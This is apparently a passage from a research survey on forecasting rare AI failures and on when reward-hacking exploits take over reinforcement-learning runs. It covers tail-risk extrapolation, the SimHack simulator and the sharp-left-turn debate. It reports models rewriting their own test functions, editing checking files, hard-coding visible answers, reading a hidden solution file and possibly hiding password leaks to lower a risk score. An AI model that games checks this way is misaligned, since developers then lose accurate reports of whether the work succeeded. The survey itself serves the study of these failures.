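Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a whole kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish this source of error from noise and curvature. Noise causes error because ten points never determine a line exactly. With the usual way of ranking the scores, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which may help explain why fewer than half of the original forecasts were too low. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than a straight line implies, and too high if the scores approach an upper limit.

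The error from a missing kind of query is harder to fix. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of queries belongs to a dangerous kind, the chance that a test of $m$ queries contains none while a deployment of $n$ contains at least one is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\right].$$

If 1 in 10,000 queries is of a dangerous kind, there is about a 90 percent chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The test's ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, and if these carry little information about the dangerous kind, no method of extrapolating from them can help.

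Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply starts with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend in model size. The test was harsh because it picked the worst deployment size for each model and used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test in the original experiments. In another of their experiments, with a similar score and one small model, forecasts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. The method's errors evidently depend on the score and the sample size, so accurate forecasts for one behavior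 don't guarantee accurate forecasts for another.

A true change in the distribution is worse, and it can matter a great deal even when the overall difference is small. Schwarzer and Niekum construct a case in which two queries in every $n$ come from a new, much riskier kind. For a deployment of a million queries, the KL divergence between the test and deployment distributions is at most 0.00003 nats. Yet the score that one query in a million exceeds can be 10 units higher in deployment, enough to raise the chance of failure from one in a million to near certainty. Heavy-tailed errors make the KL penalty ineffective for a similar reason, since a few extreme cases barely affect the divergence.

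In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured each query's probability of producing one fixed sentence rather than any harmful answer, so their measure is itself a proxy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer directly. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model.

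Angell and colleagues found that innocent-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. A test with one wording of each request therefore covers only a little of what users will type. The researchers accurately forecast the worst case in 70 percent of the rewordings from the other 30 percent. This was an easy test, because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and both could contain rewordings of the same request.

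Another option is to search deliberately for the missing kinds of query. But an adversarial search that finds extreme failures doesn't show how probable they are in ordinary use, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise probabilities for individual rare events and suggests using them in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. That would make the points on the line more precise but wouldn't add the missing kinds of query.

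Schwarzer and Niekum propose to change the model instead, by training it until the forecast from a small test matches its worst results on a large one. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies, but a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training also turns the risk score into a target, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model could lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks when they checked two trained models.

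### Which assumptions a stronger optimizer breaks

The forecasts assume that the model stays the same, the queries keep coming from the same distribution, and nobody adapts to what the system does. Giving a fixed optimizer a larger search budget preserves all three assumptions, so the method is most likely to work in that case. To forecast exploits, the developer would measure the probability that the agent uses one on each task, which requires a way to recognize the exploit.

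Reinforcement learning breaks the first assumption because it changes the model's probabilities at every step. Best-of-n sampling can make any given answer at most n times as likely, but training has no such limit. A forecast made before training applies to the model as it was then, so the developer would have to measure again as training proceeds.

A more capable searcher can break the second assumption. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous than Haiku's at the same number of queries, and the danger rose faster as the number grew. The two models therefore had different lines, and measuring only Haiku's would not have been enough to derive Sonnet's. With a small sample from each, the forecasts picked the better use of a fixed budget 63 percent of the time, compared with 54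 percent for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

Adaptation breaks the third assumption and the exponential law for single tasks, which requires independent attempts. An agent that learns from its failures, as speedrunners do, becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt. It can also learn from its successes. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an exploit in each game and plays 10,000 games. If it forgets everything between games, it will use the exploit about 10 times on average. If it remembers the exploit and always uses it again, as the models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* nearly always did, it will use it about 9,000 times on average.

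## Can one predict when an exploit will take over a training run?

Because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, predicting when an exploit will become common requires a description of how those changes unfold.

Exploits spread through a feedback loop. Training can reward only answers that the model gives, so an exploit has no effect until the model happens to produce it. If the exploit then scores well, training makes it more likely, so the model produces it more often and is rewarded for it more often. The first appearance depends on chance. If a model uses an exploit once in 100,000 answers and training samples 256 answers per step, the exploit first appears after about 390 steps on average.

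How much one reward changes the model depends on the rewards that other answers to the same question get. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If only one of eight answers earns the reward, its adjusted score is 2.5. If six earn it, each gets 0.54, and if all eight do, each gets zero. A successful exploit therefore changes the model most on questions the model can't answer honestly.

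A simple calculation shows how the loop behaves over time. Suppose an exploit starts with probability $p_0$ and always earns the reward, the program draws $N$ answers per step, and each rewarded use raises the log-odds of the exploit by $c$. While the exploit is rare, its probability after $t$ steps is about

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - cNp_0t},$$

so it takes over after roughly $1/(cNp_0)$ steps. With $c = 0.02$, $N = 256$ and $p_0 = 0.1$ percent, that is about 195 steps, and an exploit ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Most of the wait looks uneventful. After 100 steps the rate has only doubled to 0.2 percent, and a straight line through those steps would put the takeover some 50,000 steps away.

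### Starting rates and competing rewards

The calculation implies that a developer who knew the starting rate could predict when the exploit would take over. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, tests this with a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one arbitrary word.

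| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but the model picked up all of them, and "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when training stopped at step 100. The evidence covers only moderately rare exploits, though Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. The frequencies in the table are all multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story. At 128 answers per step, a word with a frequency of 1/640 appears about once every five steps. A one-in-a-million exploit would take about 7,800 steps to first appear, which is longer than many training runs.

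The speed of a takeover depends on how the visible task is scored as well as on the exploit's starting rate. In a second experiment, the company's researchers kept the task and the secret word ("silver") the same and changed only the scoring of the visible task, which was to write a text that obeyed a list of rules. When the model earned reward only for obeying every rule, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When it earned partial credit for each of seven rules, "silver" took 77 steps to reach that share. Honest progress competes with the exploit for influence over the model, and the exploit spreads faster when honest progress is impossible or already complete. The company gives one figure per condition, so it is unclear how much repeated runs would differ.

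*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the same competition on programming problems, with ten runs per condition. The 4-billion-parameter model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function that tests its code. When it could solve 20 percent of the training problems at the start, exploits took over in all ten runs. When the researchers mixed in easier problems, so that it could solve 49 percent, exploits took over in 60 percent of the runs, about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier mix changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some takeovers rather than only delaying them.

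Models that start with almost the same exploit rate can also end training with very different rates. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the check always pass. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to exploit this.

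They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to be exploits. The exploit rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but it ended above 96 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers removed the exploits from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the training, that model's exploit rate also stayed near zero. In another experiment, with three small models and 2,000 examples each, exploits took over earlier when they made up 10 or 20 percent of the examples than when they made up 5 percent.

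The starting rate falls short partly because a model may use a trick often without being rewarded for it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied models that learn mathematics from an AI judge. Some such judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer. Before training, they measured how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave each of 14 trick answers and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two rates. A trick that the model uses 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time is rewarded about three times per step of 256 answers.

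A trick took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, and in all 12 it was the one with the highest product. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of those runs, and predictions based on the model's habits alone in 2. The time before a trick took hold was roughly inversely proportional to the product, as in the simple calculation. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten additional runs. In nine of them, the trick with the highest product was the first to take hold. All nine takeovers began within the predicted window, although six began early, after 62 to 73 percent of the number of steps at the window's center. Every takeover in the main runs happened on hard problems, where a rewarded trick had about 2.6 times as much influence as on easy ones.

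The original model gave any of the 14 trick answers only 19 times in about 175,000, so to get these results the researchers had to mix trick answers into its fine-tuning data. In the main runs, these answers replaced about a quarter of the examples. If the one-over rule held at the natural rate, a takeover would need roughly 70 times as many steps as the least exposed trick that took over in their runs needed, but nobody has trained for long enough to check.

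### Simulating the run beforehand

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) goes furthest in predicting the timing. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are exploits, and tries to predict the distribution of onset for a training recipe that nobody has run. A recipe is the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

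They collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, covering 33 recipes and more than 19 million attempts at programming problems. The environments had two deliberate loopholes. The first, which follows the design of Wong and colleagues, lets the model supply its own testing function. The second lets it earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the example tests shown in the problem. A detector labels every attempt as correct, an exploit or neither. For the first loophole, it checks whether the model's testing function would accept a useless program, reject a correct one or test less than the real suite.

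Deng and colleagues dispute that the starting rate alone determines onset. They found that a model that used exploits more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that rarely used them. The time to reach it also varied widely for the same model under different recipes, and it varied between repeated runs of one recipe. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's findings that the starting rate clearly affects onset when everything else stays the same, and that the task also clearly affects it when the starting rate is held fixed.

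SimHack is a simulator that ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities of the three outcomes, which it initially takes from about a thousand answers that the model gave before training. It then repeats two operations:

- It takes the next problems in the recipe's order and draws the outcomes of the attempts at random from the current probabilities.
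- It scores each outcome against the other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to shift the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't just draw.

The shift has an additive part and a multiplicative part. If $\Delta_t$ is how far the log-odds of an outcome on some problem have moved since training began, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then, apart from some smoothing between steps,

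$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t.$$

The additive term $b_t$ lets a rewarded exploit on one problem raise the chance of exploits on others. The multiplicative term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens whatever tendency has already built up. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn and on a short list of numbers for each problem, which describe how strongly it affects and responds to other problems. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to the recorded outcomes of a few reference runs.

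### How accurate the simulator was

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe and predicted the onset for the 4B model under eight recipes. They compared it with a method that needs more compute, which trains the 4B model five times on the target recipe and uses the median onset of those runs as the prediction. The table gives the average error in the predicted median onset.

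| Recipe for the 4B model | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, not used for fitting | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most exploit-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most exploit-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
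| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67. The ten small reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model.

Both methods have zero error on the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because most of its runs never reached the halfway mark. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

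It is also less surprising than it may seem that the simulator beat five real runs. The researchers repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used one half to predict the median of the other. If the exploit happens to take over late in one half, it must take over early in the other, so the two halves differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the median of all ten. A forecaster who knew that median exactly would therefore have had an error of roughly 12 percent, about the same as the simulator's. The simulator was about as accurate as this test could show, and much of the remaining error is random variation between runs.

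That luck matters to a developer who wants to stop training before an unusually early takeover. The simulator and the five real runs gave almost equally accurate predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have been taken over, with error scores of 0.079 and 0.083 respectively.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose an order for the training problems. They designed several orders meant to delay exploits, picked the four that looked best in simulation and trained the real model on them. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct solutions before onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. They don't report real runs for the designs that the simulator rejected, so some of the improvement may come from the designs themselves rather than from the simulator's selection.

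Putting the easiest problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when correct answers are too rare to compete with exploits. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that mixing in easy problems helps.

### What the forecast needs to know in advance

The simulator predicts the timing of exploits that its designers already know about and can detect. It would count an undiscovered exploit as a correct answer or a failure. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator separately for each loophole, so they did not test whether experience with one helps predict the other. Its numbers are also specific to individual problems, so it can't make predictions for problems absent from the reference runs.

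The simulator also needs a starting rate. If the model never uses an exploit on some problem in the initial sample, the simulator substitutes a small positive number, and the forecast may depend on that choice. Better estimates of tiny rates would help, but they are hard to get. A method from the research group EleutherAI for estimating very low exploit rates during training underestimated them by orders of magnitude early on. If the time until takeover is inversely proportional to the starting rate, an estimate 100 times too low makes the predicted time 100 times too long.

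A forecast of the first takeover may not predict the next one. In three of six runs with two planted tricks, Lyu and colleagues saw the second trick replace the first by step 300. Once the first trick fills most of each group, it no longer stands out, and a trick that the judge accepts more often can gain on the first if the model still uses the other occasionally. The product measured before training can't predict this because the model hasn't yet adopted the first trick.

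Exploits can also spread to tasks outside the training run. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and measured the share of solutions passing the visible tests that were exploits. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle. The kind of exploit also changed, from rewriting the checking file to hard-coding the visible answers. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI monitor identified the exploits, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

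A similar loop can occur without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models kept reusing an exploit once they had found it, although their parameters never changed. They played the word-guessing game Wordle in sequences of ten games, and the exploit was to open a hidden file that contained the solution. Two other models never did this. Some of the repetition may come from sequences in which a model was inclined to cheat from the start. Still, memory can apparently turn a rare exploit into a habit within a few games, and a simulator of training updates doesn't model that.

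The step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is evidence that findings about the loop from small models can apply to larger ones. But it is less than a sevenfold increase within one model family, and families differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced exploits less easily than its researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry exploits over from one programming problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried them over much more readily. A simulator fitted to Qwen 3 models could therefore predict takeovers later than they would happen in GPT-OSS models.

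Prediction is harder when the capability gap is larger, because the stronger model may find an exploit the weaker one never tries. In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, for example, reference runs on the small networks would have shown cars merging and none blocking the ramp, which was the exploit the larger networks found.

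## Is a larger search budget equivalent to a more capable optimizer?

Researchers can't run the much stronger optimizers they worry about, but they can give the ones they have many more attempts. On one view, a strong optimizer mostly finds in a few attempts what a weak one would find in many. More search can then substitute for more capability, and a best-of-n experiment with a large enough n shows what to expect from the next model. On the other view, a stronger optimizer does things that the weaker one would never produce in any feasible number of attempts, so the experiment misses the most important exploits.

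### Exchange rates in games and programming

The cleanest evidence for an exchange rate between training and search comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. More computation during training makes such a program stronger, and so does a larger search during play. On a 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

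Search can be traded for training only within limits. A program that already evaluates only one position per move has no search left to cut. Each program's rating also followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so extra search eventually gained little. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. If 15 times more search is worth 10 times more training, that whole range is worth about a 200-fold difference in training, which is small compared with the differences that matter for extrapolation.

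Jones also describes a toy model of the exchange view. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, and in Hex a program with twice the compute won roughly that often. This similarity suggests that playing strength might depend only on how many strategies a player can choose from, though Jones says it may be a coincidence.

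Hex is a favorable case for this view because a beginner can place a token anywhere a champion can. A weak program that tries enough moves will therefore try the winning one. Jones saw no sudden jumps in strength as compute increased, but he thinks this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which also have a fixed set of legal moves.

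Work on language models measures the same trade with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on programming problems. If $Q$ is the pass rate and $C$ the training compute, their formula amounts to

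$$-\log Q = A\, C^{-a}\, k^{-s},$$

where $A$ and $a$ are fitted constants and the exponent $s$ grows with $C$. They fitted it to smaller models and at most 32 attempts, and its predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

Because $s$ grows with training, extra attempts help a well-trained model more than a poorly trained one, so the weaker model needs more attempts to match each of the stronger model's attempts as the search gets larger. Suppose a weak model has $-\log Q = 2$ on one attempt (a pass rate of 14 percent) and $s = 0.3$, while a strong one has $-\log Q = 1$ (37 percent) and $s = 0.4$. The weak model needs 10 attempts to match one by the strong model, and about 4,700 to match 100, or 47 for each one.

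*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses a different formula for the loss, in which model size, training data and number of samples each contribute a separate term. More samples shrink only their own term, so no amount of sampling makes up for a model that is too small. But under the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, any model's pass rate approaches 100 percent with enough attempts. It is hard to tell which formula is right from a few dozen attempts. Computation per attempt matters too, since a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts with the same total computation. In the example above, if the weak model needed a tenth of the computation per attempt, then at equal computation it would match one attempt by the strong model but do much worse than a hundred.

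### The exchange depends on the checker

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that repeated sampling makes a correct answer more likely to be available but doesn't ensure that it is selected. When the selector is a flawed proxy, more search is no longer interchangeable with more training.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, show this in a model simple enough to solve. A predictor makes $k$ guesses at a number, and a judge favors the guesses closest to its own estimate. If that estimate is correct and the judge always picks the closest guess, the average squared error shrinks like $1/k^2$. If the estimate is far enough from the truth, the error falls and then rises as $k$ grows, because the chosen guess approaches the wrong estimate. They also found a best number of samples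 when small language models answered grade-school mathematics problems and other models judged the answers. In their theory, the advantage of more guesses over more training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

Two systems can therefore earn the same score from a judge but serve the goal differently. A well-trained predictor earns the score with guesses near the truth, while a poorly trained one can earn it by making so many guesses that the judge wrongly scores some of them highly. An exchange rate between search and training measured by the judge's score need not hold for the goal.

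### Larger policies against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy exploits a proxy more. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although the researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy models the human demonstrations better but doesn't optimize the proxy harder.

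Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes is evidence that size alone does not make a policy overoptimize a reward model more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to support its choice of policy. But the two sizes are only five times apart, and Gao and colleagues say that they may have missed a trend. Both policies could also do nothing except write text for the reward model to score. Neither could tamper with the scoring, so the experiment compared two optimizers with the same options.

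Results are less consistent across a wider range of policy sizes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter judge compared pairs of new stories, and the policy learned from its judgments. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. When the smaller judge wrote out its reasoning before each judgment, larger policies' gold scores peaked earlier.

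| Policy size | Step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | near the end of the run, about 460 |
| 4B | about 320 |
| 8B | about 130 |

The 8B policy also reached the highest peak before it declined. A developer who measured the 4B policy and trained the 8B policy for the same number of steps would have trained far past the best stopping point. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

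Raychev and colleagues say larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not identify the mechanism. Their results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence, not by training steps. Both results could be true if larger policies moved further from their starting points at each step in Raychev's experiment, although in Gao's the 6B policy moved less per step than the 1.2B policy. The surviving KL records for the story-writing runs are too rough to settle this.

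Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling on the same policy. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to produce the same gain in gold score and the later drop. KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning optimizes more weakly.

The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but later reached a higher gold score than sampling ever did. A forecast of reinforcement learning based on the sampling results would have been too optimistic about the early part of the run and too pessimistic about its best point, but roughly right overall. This supports using one algorithm's results to predict another's when both start from the same model, but it is not evidence about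 a model that can do something new.

### An exploit with five steps

How much extra search it takes to make up for lower skill depends heavily on how many steps must all succeed. If an exploit works only when five independent steps all succeed, an agent with a 1 percent chance at each step succeeds once in $100^5$, or 10 billion, attempts on average, while an agent with a 10 percent chance at each step succeeds once in 100,000. The weaker agent therefore needs 100,000 times as many attempts, though it is only ten times less likely to complete each step. In general, if one agent is $r$ times as likely as another to complete each of $L$ steps, the weaker agent needs $r^L$ times as many attempts.

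| Steps | Attempts at 1% per step | Attempts at 10% per step | Search that tenfold skill replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 times |
| 5 | 10 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 times |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 10 billion | 10 billion times |

Deng and colleagues recorded about 19 million attempts in all the training runs behind their simulator. If each of five steps had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that even one of those attempts would succeed at all five would be about 0.2 percent. With a 10 percent chance per step, about 190 attempts would succeed, and reinforcement learning could have amplified them.

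The rate of 15 to 10 in Hex looks modest next to these figures, partly because it compares search with training compute. Ten times the training may raise an agent's chance of success at each step by much less than tenfold. To forecast from the table, a developer would need to know how that chance grows with training.

The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing until the end. If it can tell after each step whether that step worked, and can resume from there, the numbers of tries needed for each step add instead of multiplying. The weaker agent then needs about 500 tries and the stronger one about 50, so a tenfold increase in skill is again equivalent to only a tenfold increase in search budget.

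Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an example of this with images in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*. Their system represents a picture as a sequence of codes, each chosen from about 64,000, that runs from the general idea to the details. Any beginning of the sequence can be turned into a complete, if vague, picture. Without using a trained image generator, they tried codes at random, used a scoring model to compare each partial picture with the written request, and extended the best five. This produced coherent pictures that matched the request. Such a search is infeasible under the more common scheme, in which each code describes one patch of the picture, because the early codes contain little information about the whole picture. The search would have to try full combinations, and just three codes have about 260 trillion possible combinations.

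A large search can replace a capable optimizer when partial progress is visible. For exploits, whether partial progress is visible depends on the environment. A programming agent trying to edit a test file can correct one step at a time if it sees a specific error message after each failed attempt, but it has to get everything right at once if it sees only a final score.

### Reweighting and discovery

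*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers terms for this difference. Training is "elicitation" if it makes behavior the model could already produce more likely, and "creation" if it brings new behavior within reach. A behavior counts as within reach if the model could practically produce it within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Mathematical possibility would be too weak a test, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability. Llama, for instance, would need about $10^{582}$ attempts to produce the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by automated search.

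Some behavior is common in the base policy, and some is rare but turns up if one samples enough. Training on a reward can amplify either kind. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

for any two answers $a$ and $b$ with rewards $R(a)$ and $R(b)$. Suppose $a$ is an exploit, a million times rarer than the honest answer $b$, and earns one more point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses the exploit about 2 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, it uses the exploit more than 99 percent of the time. This looks like a sudden new ability, but the exploit was always there for anyone who drew a few million samples.

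Other behavior lies behind what Li and Liu call a barrier, because the model would have to pass through a series of unlikely intermediate states to reach it. Rewarding finished answers doesn't help if none of them succeed. Crossing the barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for example with a search that keeps promising partial results, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or new information. If the model lacks the necessary material, training on rewards or on its own answers can't supply it.

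Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary between exploits within reach and those behind a barrier depends on the search budget. A company that draws a million samples can reach the five-step exploit at 10 percent per step, but the same exploit is behind a barrier for an academic who draws a thousand. The distinction is useful only if the budget is stated, and then it gives much the same information as the table above.

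Researchers disagree about which kind of change reinforcement learning usually produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the share of problems they could solve in 256 attempts fell during training. The paper concludes that the original model already contained every reasoning path in the trained one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) agrees that original models often catch up given many attempts, but cautions that pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, is an imperfect measure of what a model can reach.

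The opposing evidence includes results on a family of puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and after reinforcement learning in several stages it solved all of them. It is unclear whether training created this ability. If every puzzle were equally hard, 12,800 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of about one in 4,300, and a training run makes enough attempts to find successes that rare. But the 12,800 samples from the original model gave no sign that training would lead it to solve every puzzle.

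*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how a little guidance from a teacher can help when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail. The failed attempts get the same score, so training has nothing to reinforce. The method selects problems at the edge of the model's ability and adds guidance to a few of them, so that some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can continue from there. This improved the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

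If exploits behave like solutions to mathematics problems, these results give qualified support to heavy sampling as a forecasting method. A developer who samples the base policy thoroughly before training will find many of the exploits that training would amplify. The method will miss exploits that depend on outside help, such as a single example in the fine-tuning data or a hint in a document.

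### Do new options break old trends?

Some AI safety researchers think that the exchange view fails in the cases that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one version of the problem a "context disaster". A system with few options may behave well because the option that scores best happens to be harmless. When it gains more options, a different one scores best, and that one may be terrible. He has often used the example of an AI that makes people smile. A weak one would do so by pleasing them, and a very powerful one might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Good behavior in the first situation gives no statistical assurance about the second, because such assurances assume that the situation stays the same. The highway simulation of Pan and colleagues, in which only the larger networks learned to block the ramp,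 is a small-scale example.

Nate Soares, of the same institute, made a related argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems' abilities will eventually work far outside the situations they trained on, and that the methods that had kept them aligned will not carry over. He argues that many paths lead to general competence because false beliefs and bad plans get corrected by experience whatever one's goals are, while nothing similar corrects a goal that differs slightly from the intended one. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more descendants, but once people could reason well enough to invent technology, they also invented contraception. If he is right, the gap between proxy and goal measured before the turn is a poor guide to the gap afterward.

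Others expect more continuity. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the risk is serious, but expects abilities to improve gradually enough for weaker systems to show many of the relevant failures first. He argues that having to get the first critical attempt right doesn't mean people can learn nothing from earlier attempts. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training fails. He says evolution produced brains that learn but did not train people to do science, and that rapid progress came when people began passing what they had learned to the next generation. AI developers already train directly for the abilities they want, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of rapid progress.

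The five-step example shows how both sides can describe the same facts. Suppose three successive models have success rates of 1, 10 and 50 percent per step, and a developer tests each with 10,000 attempts at the whole exploit. The expected number of successes is 0.000001 for the first model, 0.1 for the second and about 310 for the third. The models' skill at each step improved steadily, as Christiano would expect, and someone who tested the individual steps would have expected the third model to succeed. But a developer who counted only finished exploits would most likely have seen none from the first two models and hundreds from the third.

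Gradual improvement is a weaker defense when an exploit depends on one missing fact, such as where the scoring program is stored, rather than on a chain of skills. A model that has read the fact in its training data may succeed on its first attempt, so there may be no intermediate model.

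## What do speedrunning records show about how exploits are discovered?

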